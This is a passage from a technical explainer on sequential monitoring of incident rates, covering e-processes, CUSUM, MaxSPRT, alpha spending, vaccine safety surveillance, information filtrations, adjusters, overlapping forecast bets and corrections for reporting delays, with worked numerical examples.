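Summing the e-processes gives a more general form of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, another classical method. Taking the largest instead gives a CUSUM. The table shows both procedures and a single e-process over ten weeks in which the rate seems to rise from week six.

| Week | Incidents | Single e-process | CUSUM | Sum of weekly bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
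| 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1.86 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.43 | 6.93 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.48 | 2.94 | 9.62 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.17 | 7.14 | 25.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.42 | 8.66 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.45 | 21.0 | 81.2 |

The sum passes 20 in week eight and the CUSUM in week ten, while the single e-process is still at 3.45.

Shin and colleagues call such a statistic an e-detector if, under the null hypothesis, its expected value at every stopping time is at most the expected number of steps up to that time. The sum qualifies because the regulator puts in one new dollar a week and no bet has a positive expected gain. If the regulator stops when M first reaches 1/α, M is at least 1/α at that time, and its expected value is at most the expected number of weeks until then. The average run length is therefore at least 1/α weeks. The proof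 does not require the weekly data to be independent or identically distributed.

The line at 20 therefore gives a much weaker guarantee here than it did for an e-process. It guarantees an average of at least 20 weeks before a false alarm with weekly data, and at least 20 days with daily data. To guarantee an average of 20 years with weekly data, the line has to be at 1,040. Shin and colleagues' upper bound on the average delay in detecting a doubled rate is then about 50 weeks.

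The guarantee is nearly exact for the sum but can be very loose for the CUSUM. If the regulator never bets, each dollar stays a dollar, so the sum reaches 20 in week 20 while the CUSUM, which is the largest single value, stays at 1. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when nobody can compute a reliable line for the CUSUM, because with the same line the sum never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM does. With Poisson counts and a known limit, the CUSUM with its computed line of 132 is clearly the better choice.

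When the size of an increase is unknown, one can average several e-detectors, since the average is also an e-detector, though their maximum generally is not. Shin and colleagues applied such an average to the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference above 80 points. With a guarantee of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

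A regulator who insists that the probability of ever raising a false alarm be at most 5% can still start new bets, as long as the stakes total no more than one dollar. It might stake 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars in week j, which is 1/2 in the first week, 1/6 in the second and 1/12 in the third. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

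### When the past level is uncertain

The CUSUM and the e-detectors described so far detect a recent rise above the limit. To detect a rise from a past level, the regulator has to replace the limit with that level, which is hard to estimate when incidents are rare. A satellite's background rate is easy to estimate because the satellite detects a photon about every 500 microseconds, but ten incidents in 50 weeks suggest a rate of 0.2 a week with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.37.

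An error in this estimate can greatly shorten the average run length. Suppose the regulator estimates a service's past level at 0.5 a week when it was really 0.7. The CUSUM that should raise one false alarm in 20 years will then raise one about every 89 weeks, even though the service's level hasn't changed.

More data from an earlier period do not make a comparison more accurate if the background rate has since changed. *Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction* (Bu, Schuemie and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the recorded background rate of an illness was about half as high in the year before a vaccination campaign as during it. Comparing the campaign with the earlier year severely overestimated the vaccine's risk. A fixed limit avoids this problem because it is based on how much harm is acceptable and does not require an estimate of the past rate.

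### MaxSPRT

Vaccine monitors ask mainly whether the rate has been too high since the start. Each new vaccine gets its own count, and if the vaccine causes harm, the excess is usually there from the first doses. Their usual test, the MaxSPRT, compares the limit with whichever higher rate fits the data best. With N events observed and Λ expected, its statistic is

N · log(N/Λ) − (N − Λ)

if N exceeds Λ, and zero otherwise. For 12 incidents against 5 expected, this is 12 × 0.875 − 7, or about 3.5.

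Davis, who helped build the US system, recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (2013) that his team first used Wald's sequential test, which needs a fixed alternative. For one new childhood vaccine, they tried both a 20% increase in risk and a doubling as the alternative, and got contradictory answers. If the true increase is 20%, for example, the data fit "no increase" better than "doubled", so a test against a doubling will tend to clear the vaccine. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff then developed the current method, which replaces the fixed alternative with the best-fitting one.

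Ville's line at 20 does not apply to this maximized ratio, and no fixed line would keep the false-alarm probability below 100% with unlimited data. The user therefore has to set a maximum length T, measured in expected events. A computer then searches for the critical value that gives a 5% probability of a false alarm before T. Kulldorff and Silva list critical values, on the log scale, of 3.297 for T = 5, 3.468 for T = 10, 3.512 for T = 12 and 3.628 for T = 20. Twelve incidents in ten weeks, which give a log ratio of 3.506, are a signal in a study planned for 20 weeks (T = 10) but not in one planned for 24 (T = 12).

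A longer plan raises the critical value only slightly but greatly improves the chance of detection. For a doubled rate, the chance rises from 44.7% with T = 5 to 92.1% with T = 20. With T = 20, a signal, if one occurs, takes about 14 weeks on average. Kulldorff and Silva argue that monitors should plan for a long period because extra months cost little once a surveillance system is running.

Like a single e-process, the MaxSPRT is slow to detect a change that comes late. The next table gives the delay, in weeks, in detecting a rate that doubles either at the start or after 200 weeks at the limit. The CUSUM figures are averages for a score that starts at zero, and the other figures assume that incidents arrive at an even pace.

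| Method | False alarms at the limit | Delay if doubled at the start | Delay if doubled after 200 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a doubled rate, line at 20 | At most 5% ever | 16 | 174 |
| Gamma mixture, φ = 1, line at 20 | At most 5% ever | 26 | 84 |
| New weekly bets with shrinking stakes, line at 20 | At most 5% ever | 17 | 58 |
| MaxSPRT planned for 400 weeks | 5% in 400 weeks | 21 | 69 |
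| CUSUM, line at 132 | One in 20 years on average | 21 | 21 |
| CUSUM, line at 960 | About 5% in 400 weeks | 32 | 32 |

The CUSUM in the last row is the fairest one to compare with the MaxSPRT, because the two have the same false-alarm probability over the same period. This CUSUM is 11 weeks slower than the MaxSPRT if the rate was high from the start and 37 weeks faster if it rose later. It has an advantage here because the rate doubles, which is the increase it assumes.

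### The planned schedule and alpha spending

In practice, studies often run longer or shorter than planned. Bu and colleagues simulated a harmless vaccine with ten expected events a month for 24 months. The MaxSPRT raised a false alarm in 4.6% of runs when planned for 24 monthly looks, 6.6% when planned for 12 but continued to 24, and 4.0% when planned for 36 but stopped at 24. Stopping early therefore wasted some power. With only 500 runs, each figure is uncertain by about one percentage point, but the direction of the differences is certain because all three plans used the same data with different critical values.

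Alpha spending gives the user more control over when false alarms may happen. The user chooses a function F(t), the false-alarm probability allowed up to time t, which rises to 5% at the end of the study. Each look uses the lowest threshold that keeps the total false-alarm probability within F(t). Suppose the regulator looks twice and allows 2.5% by week five and 5% by week ten. It then raises an alarm if there have been at least seven incidents by week five or ten by week ten, and its total false-alarm probability is 3.8%. Its chance of detecting a doubled rate is 24% by week five and 56% by week ten, slightly better than with a single test in week ten. Silva and Maro describe how to calculate such thresholds for Poisson data at any series of testing times, and how to adapt them when earlier counts are unstable. But the regulator still has to plan how much of the 5% to keep for later looks,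 and it must stop testing once it has used all of it.

### The record of the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The Vaccine Safety Datalink began in 1990 as a joint project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and four health maintenance organizations, which insure and treat their members. It turned to rapid monitoring partly because of Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine given to more than 500,000 infants before its withdrawal in 1999. Studies found that the risk of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, was over 20 times higher 3 to 14 days after vaccination than among unvaccinated infants. According to Davis, researchers could detect the increased risk fairly easily when they later replayed the Datalink's old records as if they had arrived weekly.

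In its first three years, the new system monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each, in a population of 9.2 million people a year. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, report that it produced ten signals. Nine were spurious, and one led to a change in national vaccination policy. That was almost certainly the signal Davis describes, for a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox that roughly doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections (ratio 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73).

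Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests. If each test had a 5% probability of a false alarm, chance alone would produce one or two false signals. Yih and colleagues attribute the nine signals to several causes besides chance, including imprecise background rates, changes over time in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups. The sequential correction neither prevents such errors nor shows whether early users are unusual. For the shingles vaccine Shingrix, early monitoring indicated a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reports that the increase did not last.

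The Datalink later monitored the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines every week for 23 serious outcomes among 10.2 million eligible members of eight health plans (*Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination*, 2021). After more than 11.8 million doses, no outcome had met the threshold for a signal (*Study reports on adverse events after COVID-19 mRNA vaccination*, Healthcare Purchasing News). The study compared the first three weeks after vaccination with the next three, so it did not need a historical baseline. For the rarer outcomes, the intervals were too wide to exclude a meaningful increase in risk.

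Retrospective studies elsewhere suggest that the MaxSPRT can detect safety problems. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the test monthly on the past records of over 43 million vaccinated people, with an adjustment for late insurance claims. It gave signals for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in data up to April 30, 2021, and for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in data up to September 30, 2021. Both dates were before the Korean authorities acted, but the authorities did not have these signals at the time because the analysis was done later. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a similar test of drugs, using past data from about eight million insured people, in which the MaxSPRT found the known risks of four out of five drugs.

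### Bayesian surveillance

Bu and colleagues propose dropping the planned schedule. They start with a prior distribution for the vaccine's effect, update it whenever data arrive, and raise an alarm once the posterior probability of an increased risk passes a threshold such as 95%. This probability is closer to what a regulator wants to know than a p-value or an e-value. If the prior correctly describes the services a regulator monitors, then with a 95% threshold no more than 5% of alarms will concern services within the limit, however often the regulator checks the data.

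That guarantee differs from a 5% false-alarm probability for each safe service, as the incident example shows. Suppose the rate, as a multiple of the limit, has the same gamma prior that the mixture used, with φ = 1. After N incidents with Λ expected, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds the limit equals the probability that a Poisson count with mean Λ + 1 is at most N. For 12 incidents against 5 expected, it is 99.1%.

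This is almost the same calculation as an ordinary one-sided test, with one extra incident on each side. In week ten, both the Bayesian alarm and the ordinary test go off at ten incidents. If the true rate equals the limit and the regulator looks every week, the chance of a false alarm is 5.8% within ten weeks and keeps rising toward 100%. The prior makes early alarms harder to trigger, but its influence shrinks as data accumulate.

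Bu and colleagues compared their method with MaxSPRT on six US databases covering more than 360 million patients. Their method gave far fewer false signals, kept a high chance of detecting real effects, and estimated the size of those effects more accurately. But it also corrects for bias, using outcomes that the vaccines are not thought to cause, so the comparison does not show that a posterior threshold alone can control the errors that come from repeatedly checking the data.

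## Whose information the guarantee depends on

The guarantees described so far assume that whoever decides when to stop knows only what has already gone into the calculation. Staff who monitor incidents usually know more. The official count may include only closed cases, while the staff also read first reports, drafts and emails about open ones. If they use this knowledge only to decide when to stop, it can't raise the chance that the monitor ever crosses its alarm line, but it can inflate the e-value they quote at a time they choose.

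### The information record

An information record, or filtration, is a formal list of what someone knows at each moment, and it can only grow. A rule is a stopping time for a given record if the record alone determines, at every moment, whether to stop. For someone who sees only closed cases, "stop at the third closed case" is a stopping time, but "stop at the third complaint" is not, because it requires seeing complaints.

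An e-process must be an e-value at every stopping time, and the available stopping times depend on the record used to decide when to stop. A finer record, which contains everything in the original and more, allows more stopping rules, and the process may not be an e-value under some of the new ones. For example, if a monitor uses final counts, a colleague who has seen a draft report has information about a count that the monitor hasn't yet received, so the guarantee may not hold if that colleague decides when to stop.

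Sokolova and Sokolov therefore advise people who run clinical trials to write down what information was available at each look and which decisions could depend on it.

### Stopping after five calm days

In some cases the effect is large enough to measure. Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, take the example of a portfolio manager who marks each trading day as volatile (1) or calm (0). The null hypothesis is that the days are independent and all have the same probability of being volatile. They test it with two processes:

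- The universal-inference e-process works directly on the sequence of days. It compares a model in which each day depends on the day before with the best-fitting model that the null hypothesis allows.
- The conformal test martingale first turns each day into a score between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual the day is compared with the days so far, using a random number to break ties. If the null hypothesis is true, the scores are independent and uniformly distributed. The process then multiplies its capital by ½ plus the score, which is 1 on average.

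The conformal process is fair to someone who sees only the scores. The scores are a coarser record than the sequence itself, because nobody can work out the days from them.

Choe and Ramdas simulated days that each had a 30% chance of being volatile, so the null hypothesis was true, and stopped each simulation after the first five calm days in a row. Over 10,000 simulations, the mean value at stopping was 0.25 (± 0.008) for the universal-inference process and 1.39 (± 0.017) for the conformal process. The conformal process therefore exceeded 1, the highest mean an e-value can have under the null hypothesis.

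The first two days show how this happens. On day one there is nothing to compare with, so the score is the random number whether the day was volatile or calm. The average payoff on day two is 1.175 if day one was volatile and 0.925 if it was calm. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell these cases apart and faces a fair bet, since 0.3 × 1.175 + 0.7 × 0.925 = 1. Someone who sees the days can stop after a calm first day and continue after a volatile one, which gives an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.175 = 1.05. Waiting for five calm days uses the same kind of knowledge over more days.

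The excess is sometimes smaller. For a test of a normal mean that ignores the scale of the data, Choe and Ramdas cite a stopping rule based on the size of the first observation, which gives an average of 1.19. One standard version of the conformal process, which splits its capital between betting in each direction and not betting, showed no excess in their simulations, though no theorem rules it out.

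### What extra information cannot change

The bound on false alarms is much more robust. Suppose a process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 or more under the null hypothesis. No matter who stops it or why, it can be at 20 or above when stopped only if it reached that level at some point. Even someone with perfect foresight therefore cannot raise the probability of a false alarm above 5%. Choe and Ramdas call this result the lifting lemma. It also covers confidence sequences and anytime-valid p-values.

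A guarantee about an average, by contrast, can fail when the decision to stop uses information about the future. Someone with perfect foresight could always stop at the highest value the process will ever reach. Ville's inequality allows the probability that this maximum is at least x to be as high as 1/x for every x above 1, and a quantity with exactly those probabilities has an infinite average. Choe and Ramdas prove that, for many commonly used test martingales, the average of the highest value so far grows without limit even when the null hypothesis is true.

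### A monitor that waits for final counts

Suppose the regulator enters each week's incidents only after investigators have closed every case, which always takes four weeks. It makes the same weekly bet on a doubled rate as before. Its staff already have drafts for the four weeks still under investigation that happen to be accurate.

The staff publish the e-value just before the first week without incidents enters the calculation. If the true rate equals the limit, the published value averages 1.65, because each week with incidents raises the e-value and the staff leave out the week that would have lowered it. They may not intend to mislead anyone. A manager who says "let's hold the report until those two new cases are in" follows much the same rule.

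The alarm is unaffected because the capital on any date depends only on final counts and on bets that the regulator fixed in advance. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is therefore still at most 5%.

This changes if the drafts influence the bets. Suppose the staff bet on a doubled rate in weeks for which they have seen a draft report, and bet nothing in other weeks. Their capital then never falls. At the limit rate it grows by an average of 24% a week and is certain to pass 20 eventually. The lifting lemma does not apply, because it requires a process that someone with only the coarser record could calculate. A regulator whose staff read drafts therefore has to fix each week's bet before the first report from that week can arrive.

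### Adjusters and their cost

If the regulator wants to quote an e-value at any moment, whatever its staff know, it can shrink the value with an adjuster. This is an increasing function A that satisfies

∫ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1, with the integral running from 1 to infinity.

The regulator applies A to the highest value that the e-process has reached so far. The chance that this maximum is x or more is at most 1/x, whoever observes it. In the worst case the chance is exactly 1/x, which corresponds to a probability density of 1/x². The average of the adjusted value is then the integral of A(x)/x², which is at most 1.

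A simple adjuster is √x − 1. In the incident example, 12 incidents in ten weeks gave an e-value of 27.6. If that is the highest value so far, the adjuster reduces it to about 4.3. The table compares this adjuster with two others that Choe and Ramdas discuss. The mixture adjuster is (x − 1 − log x)/(log x)². The zeroing adjuster is 2x/(log x)² when x is at least 7.39 and zero otherwise.

| Highest e-value so far | √x − 1 | Mixture | Zeroing |
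|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 27.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 21 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 5,239 | 10,478 |

When the evidence x is very strong, the mixture and zeroing adjusters reduce it only by a factor that depends on the logarithm of x, while the square root reduces it far more. With only a dozen incidents, every adjuster removes most of the evidence. In the five-calm-days simulation, the mixture adjuster reduced the conformal process's mean from 1.39 to 0.60.

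The required adjustment is the same however much the staff know, because the bound behind it already allows for perfect foresight. Choe and Ramdas also prove a partial converse. Any increasing function of the highest value so far that works for every e-process and every finer record must satisfy the integral condition. This does not rule out less conservative methods for particular problems, but one natural candidate, a formula using both the highest and the current value, still averaged 1.09 in the five-calm-days simulation, above the limit of 1.

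A regulator that only wants to know when to raise an alarm should not use an adjuster, since the raw process with its line at 20 is already valid. Adjusters are useful for reporting the strength of evidence and for combining monitors. If E is an e-process for everything the staff know and E′ is one for a coarser record, then

½ · E + ½ · A(highest value of E′ so far)

is an e-process for everything the staff know. Choe and Ramdas used this average on five years of returns from the S&P 500, an index of US shares. The universal-inference process responded to the cluster of volatile days in March 2020 and the adjusted conformal process to a change in 2022, so only the average registered both.

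They measured the loss of power on simulated data in which the probability of a 1 switched between 30% and 50% every 100 observations. At the 10% level, the average with an adjuster detected the departure from the null hypothesis in 65 of 100 runs, compared with 84 for a plain average that lacks the guarantee. When the probability changed by 30 percentage points or more, both detected the departure in every run. Because an adjuster uses the highest value so far, the adjusted value never falls, which can matter if later data weaken the evidence against the null hypothesis.

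### Bets that overlap

Delay causes another problem if a new bet begins before the previous one has settled. For example, an economist who each month forecasts inflation three months ahead always has several forecasts waiting for an outcome. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) defines e-values at lag h for such cases. The payoff E_t, which settles at time t, must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything known at time t − h.

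At lag 1, one can multiply the payoffs, as with the regulator's weekly bets, because each is fair given everything that came before. At a longer lag h, the last payoff is fair only given what was known h steps earlier, and the product includes other payoffs that have settled since then. If those payoffs tend to be large when the last one is large, the product can average more than 1.

For example, suppose the regulator receives a total for the past two weeks at the end of every week. At the limit rate it expects one incident per total, so 2^N · e^(−1) is a fair payoff, where N is now the two-week total. But the total for weeks one and two and the total for weeks two and three both include week two, so an incident in that week raises both payoffs. Their product averages 1.65, and after ten such totals the product averages 90, even though each bet is fair on its own.

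Arnold and colleagues solve this by splitting the payoffs into h interleaved streams. With two-week totals, one stream contains weeks 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and the other contains weeks 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. The payoffs within a stream do not overlap, so their product is fair, and the regulator averages the h products:

(1/h) · (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_h), where P_k is the product of the payoffs in stream k.

This average is an e-value on a date fixed in advance, but it may not be one at a stopping time, because each stream is fair only for someone who looks when that stream's bets settle. At the end of week two, the bet on weeks two and three is still open, but the regulator already knows what happened in week two. If the regulator stops when week two was quiet and otherwise waits one more week, the average has an expected value of 1.12 under the null hypothesis, above the limit of 1 for an e-value.

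Arnold and colleagues prove that the expected value is at most 1 if the regulator waits another h − 1 steps after deciding to stop and includes the payoffs from bets that were open when it decided. The wait is one week for two-week totals and 11 months for year-ahead forecasts issued monthly.

A regulator that needs an immediate alarm can use a higher threshold instead. It averages the highest value so far from each of the h streams and raises the alarm when this average reaches e · log(h)/α, where e ≈ 2.718. For a 5% false-alarm probability, the threshold rises from 20 to 60 for h = 3, 97 for h = 6 and 135 for h = 12. This works because the alarm bound for each stream still holds when extra information is available, so only the dependence between the streams needs a correction.

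The resulting statistic is not an e-process, so the regulator can use it to raise an alarm but not as a measure of evidence. To get a measure of evidence, Choe and Ramdas apply an adjuster to each stream and average the results. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, instead keep the e-process property by assuming the worst possible outcome for every open bet. For an open bet on a two-week total, this means multiplying by 0.37, the payoff if no incident occurs. Longer lags leave more bets open, so the reduction soon becomes severe.

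### When independent counts avoid the problem

For weekly Poisson counts, the ordinary product works without separate streams or a higher alarm line, even if each count arrives four weeks late. The regulator must enter the weeks in order, and each count must be final. The weeks do not overlap, and each week's count is independent of earlier counts. A bet that the regulator fixed before the week began is therefore fair given everything that happened earlier, including incidents still under investigation.

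This also lets staff who have seen drafts avoid using an adjuster, which would shrink the e-value. After deciding to publish, they wait four weeks, until every week up to the date of the decision is final, and include all of those weeks. In the earlier example, including the quiet week that they wanted to leave out multiplies the published value by 0.61, which brings its average from 1.65 back to 1.

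The remedy requires independence given everything the staff know. Suppose a draft report describes a faulty software update that is still in use. The update also makes incidents in later weeks more likely, so bets on those weeks are no longer fair to anyone who has read the report. Overlapping totals are not independent either, so a regulator that receives rolling two-week or monthly figures should ask for the separate weekly counts.

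### Evidence from inflation forecasts

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) illustrates the practical drawbacks of long lags. Grob and colleagues tested nine forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Each forecast was a probability distribution. If such forecasts are calibrated, actual inflation falls below the 10% point 10% of the time, below the 20% point 20% of the time, and so on. The e-values came from bets against this pattern, in the direction past errors suggested. Grob and colleagues replayed past data month by month and compared the results with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check that they ran once on the whole period.

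At the one-month horizon, where bets don't overlap, the sequential method detected failures that the single test missed. One euro-area example is a dynamic factor model, which summarizes many economic series in a few common trends. Its e-value stayed near 1 for most of the period, then rose sharply from late 2022 and reached about 10 million, because the model had underestimated its uncertainty during the surge in inflation. The single test gave a p-value of 0.815. In the United States, the same type of model overstated its uncertainty in the 1990s and understated it in the early 2000s. These errors largely canceled out over the full period, and the single test gave a p-value of 0.97, although the e-value had reached about 10,000 in the 1990s.

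The method lost power at longer horizons. For the US factor model at six months, the financial crisis of 2008–2009 did not immediately produce strong evidence, which built up only during the pandemic shock in 2021. For a simple rolling average in the euro area at 12 months, the e-values stayed flat, although the single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.01. That p-value is doubtful because the test assumes independent observations, and forecasts a year ahead overlap heavily.

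The higher alarm line explains only part of this loss. Grob and colleagues treat an e-value of about 100 as clear evidence, and the penalty for 12 months raises that line to 675. Splitting the data probably matters more. The euro area had only 175 monthly forecasts, so each of the 12 streams contained about 14, and the bets in each stream could draw on only those few observations. The method still detected very large errors. For one group of US models, which were far too confident during the financial crisis, the e-values reached between 10^15 and 10^36, depending on the model and horizon.

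### Two groups with different delays

When a regulator or company compares two versions of a product, the versions may differ in how soon they cause harm as well as how often. A memory leak, for example, may crash some devices within minutes and others after hours. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, ask how many events each version would have caused by now if every device in the test had run it. They treat the time and size of each device's outcome under either version as fixed but partly unknown, and only the assignment of versions to devices as random.

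With half the devices in each group, the estimate for a version is twice the number of events seen in its group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two estimates. The usual way to build a confidence sequence requires an information record in which the error of this estimate is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. Lindon and Kallus prove that, in general, no such record exists.

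To see why, suppose one device would crash in week one with the new version and in week three with the old one. By the end of week one, the true effect is one extra crash. If the device received the new version, the estimate is 2 and the error is +1. If it received the old version, the estimate is 0 and the error is −1. By the end of week three, the device would have crashed once under either version, so the true effect is zero. The estimate and the error are then both +2 if it received the new version and both −2 if it received the old one. An error of +1 in week one therefore always becomes +2, and an error of −1 always becomes −2. Because anyone who knows the week-one error can predict the week-three error, no choice of record can make the error a fair game.

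The error for a single version can be a martingale only in an unusual record, where each device's group becomes known when the device would crash under that version. If the record contains the group from the start, the next error is predictable. If the record contains the group only once the device actually crashes, the error can change before the change can be computed from the record. The two versions need different records because their crash times differ.

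Lindon and Kallus therefore construct a separate 97.5% confidence sequence for each version. Each sequence has at most a 2.5% chance of ever missing the truth, so by a union bound, both are correct throughout with a probability of at least 95%. The interval for the effect is the difference between the two estimates, plus or minus the sum of their margins of error. The guarantee holds even though nobody can observe the records used in the proof, because the chance of ever missing the truth does not depend on who is looking.

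Even at a single fixed date, the exact variance of the estimated effect depends on how the same device would behave under both versions. Nobody can observe that, so statisticians use an upper bound on the variance. With equal groups and plenty of data, the repair's union-bound interval is no wider than one based on that upper bound, and it is up to 29% narrower if nearly all the uncertainty comes from one version.

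In a simulation with 500 units, the new version produced outcomes sooner but of lower value, so it looked better at first and worse later. The intervals for the effect contained the true value at all times in 99.0% of 200 random assignments, against a target of 95%. The corresponding figures were 96.0% for the old version's intervals and 97.0% for the new version's, slightly below their target of 97.5%, but chance could explain the shortfalls. Lindon and Kallus also applied the method to a real software test that counted devices running out of memory, and detected an increase under the new version almost immediately.

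Their guarantee is approximate and becomes accurate only as events accumulate, because it uses a normal approximation to the error. A software test with thousands of devices can record enough events quickly, but a comparison based on a dozen serious incidents may never have enough. The exact Poisson methods are safer for such small counts, provided that both groups have the same delays.

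## Reports that arrive late

If every incident is eventually reported, the regulator can wait until each week's count is final and then use the methods for complete data. The wait is short if no report takes more than four weeks, but it can be very long if delays vary. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of eight weeks. Half of all reports then arrive within five and a half weeks, but a week's count takes 24 weeks to become 95% complete. The regulator could detect a doubled rate in about 16 weeks with prompt reports, but it needs about 40 if it waits for each count to be 95% complete.

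Such a wait is too long for flu vaccines, because Americans mostly get them in October and November. *Accessing the Freshest Feasible Data for Conducting Active Influenza Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Yih, Zichittella and colleagues, 2015) reports that even the newest settled insurance data in a US monitoring program were six to nine months old on average. Yih and colleagues therefore used fresh but incomplete data, which allowed ten analyses within one flu season.

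Anyone who uses incomplete data has to compare the number of reports received so far with the number expected by now. This requires an assumption about how fast reports arrive, and a wrong assumption can cause false alarms or false reassurance.

### Late reports and missing reports

Let F(u) be the share of incidents reported within u weeks. As u grows, F(u) rises to 100% if every incident is eventually reported, but levels off lower down if some never are.

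The difference between delayed and concealed reports matters because waiting brings in only the delayed ones. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of eight weeks, the regulator has reports of 43% of the incidents that have occurred so far after ten weeks of monitoring, and 85% after a year. If companies instead report 43% of incidents immediately and conceal the rest, the share is still 43% after a year.

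Permanent under-reporting can also hide a dangerous service. If companies report only half of their incidents, a service with twice the allowed rate produces as many reports as the limit permits, and correcting for delay will not reveal the excess. To detect it, the regulator needs outside evidence, such as an audit of hospital records. From here on, we assume that every incident is eventually reported.

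### How many reports to expect

To find the expected number of reports, take each past moment s separately. At the limit rate λ₀(s), a short period of length ds around s produces λ₀(s) ds incidents on average. By the present time t, these incidents are t − s weeks old, so the share F(t − s) of them has reached the regulator. Adding up all past moments gives the expected reported count:

Λ_R(t) = ∫ λ₀(s) · F(t − s) ds, with the integral running from 0 to t.

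*Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual assumptions behind this formula. Incidents follow a Poisson process whose rate may vary, and reporting delays are independent of that process. If the delays are also independent of one another, the number of reports is a Poisson count too, and the numbers arriving in different weeks are independent, as the numbers of incidents are.

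For a constant limit λ₀ and exponential delays with mean m, the integral is

Λ_R(t) = λ₀ · [t − m · (1 − e^(−t/m))].

With 0.5 incidents a week and an average delay of eight weeks, we expect 5 incidents by the end of week ten but only 0.5 × (10 − 5.71) = 2.15 reports.

The formula covers only incidents that have occurred since monitoring began. In the first weeks, many incoming reports will concern older incidents, and the regulator has to leave them out. If it counted incidents by date of report, a bad period before monitoring began could set off an alarm about a service that is now safe.

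### Why ignoring delay causes no extra false alarms

A regulator that overlooks the delay compares its reports with all 5 expected incidents. This makes alarms rarer. Let N be the number of incidents so far and R the number that the regulator knows about. If every report describes a real incident since week one, R is never larger than N, and so

2^R · e^(−Λ) ≤ 2^N · e^(−Λ).

The right-hand side is the e-process for complete data, which has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the service keeps to its limit. The left-hand side can reach 20 only if the right-hand side has too, so the left-hand side also has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so. This holds for any delays, including ones that change from week to week.

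If the regulator chooses when to quote an e-value, reporting delays must also contain no information about future incidents. Suppose companies report quickly when their engineers foresee more incidents and slowly when they don't. Someone who treats a quick report as a warning, and uses it to decide when to stop, can then push the average of the quoted value above 1. The bound on false alarms still holds, as it did in the case where staff read drafts.

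The argument also requires a statistic that rises with the count. The gamma mixture does not always do so. With φ = 1, it also passes 20 if the count is still zero after nine and a half weeks. At the limit rate, the chance of no incidents in that time is under 1%, but with an average reporting delay of eight weeks, the chance of no reports is 14%. The delay therefore makes the mixture far more likely to reject a limit rate that is correct.

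A regulator can still use the mixture if it ignores crossings with a count below Λ, which it should do anyway. One more incident multiplies the mixture by (φ + N)/(φ + Λ), which is at least 1 once N has reached Λ. The mixture then does not fall as the count rises, so the comparison with complete data is valid again.

### Why ignoring delay makes a service look safe

Missing reports have the opposite effect on a claim of safety. Suppose the regulator has received no reports and calculates the 95% confidence sequence from the gamma mixture with φ = 1 as if its data were complete. The upper end is about 4.7, the largest expected count L for which e^L/(1 + L) is at most 20.

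That figure is the same whatever the true rate. If every report takes at least 12 weeks to arrive, a service that causes ten incidents a week has an upper limit of 4.7 incidents in week ten, although 100 are expected by then. That is 0.47 a week, so the regulator would announce with 95% confidence that the service is below its limit of 0.5 a week.

The error is also serious with milder delays. If the true rate is double the limit and reports take eight weeks on average, the uncorrected 95% confidence sequence has a 46% chance of missing the true expected count at some point in the first ten weeks. Its chance of ever missing should be at most 5%. Almost all these misses occur because the upper end is too low. The lower end remains reliable, for the same reason that alarms do.

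*Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025) describes the same bias in studies of how long people go without some event, such as an illness. Anyone whose event has not yet been reported looks healthy, so the estimated risk is too low. The bias is worst in short studies, where a larger share of the data is recent.

### Correcting the expected count

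The remedy is to replace the expected number of incidents with the expected number of reports:

2^R · e^(−Λ_R).

Because the reports form a Poisson process with expected count Λ_R, this is an e-process for anyone who sees only the reports. Without the correction, four reports by week ten give 2^4 · e^(−5) = 0.11, which looks like good evidence that the service is safe. The corrected value is 2^4 · e^(−2.15) = 1.87, which is weak evidence that the service is too dangerous.

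The table shows how many reports trigger an alarm when delays average eight weeks.

| Week | Expected incidents | Share reported | Expected reports | Alarm at, uncorrected | Alarm at, corrected |
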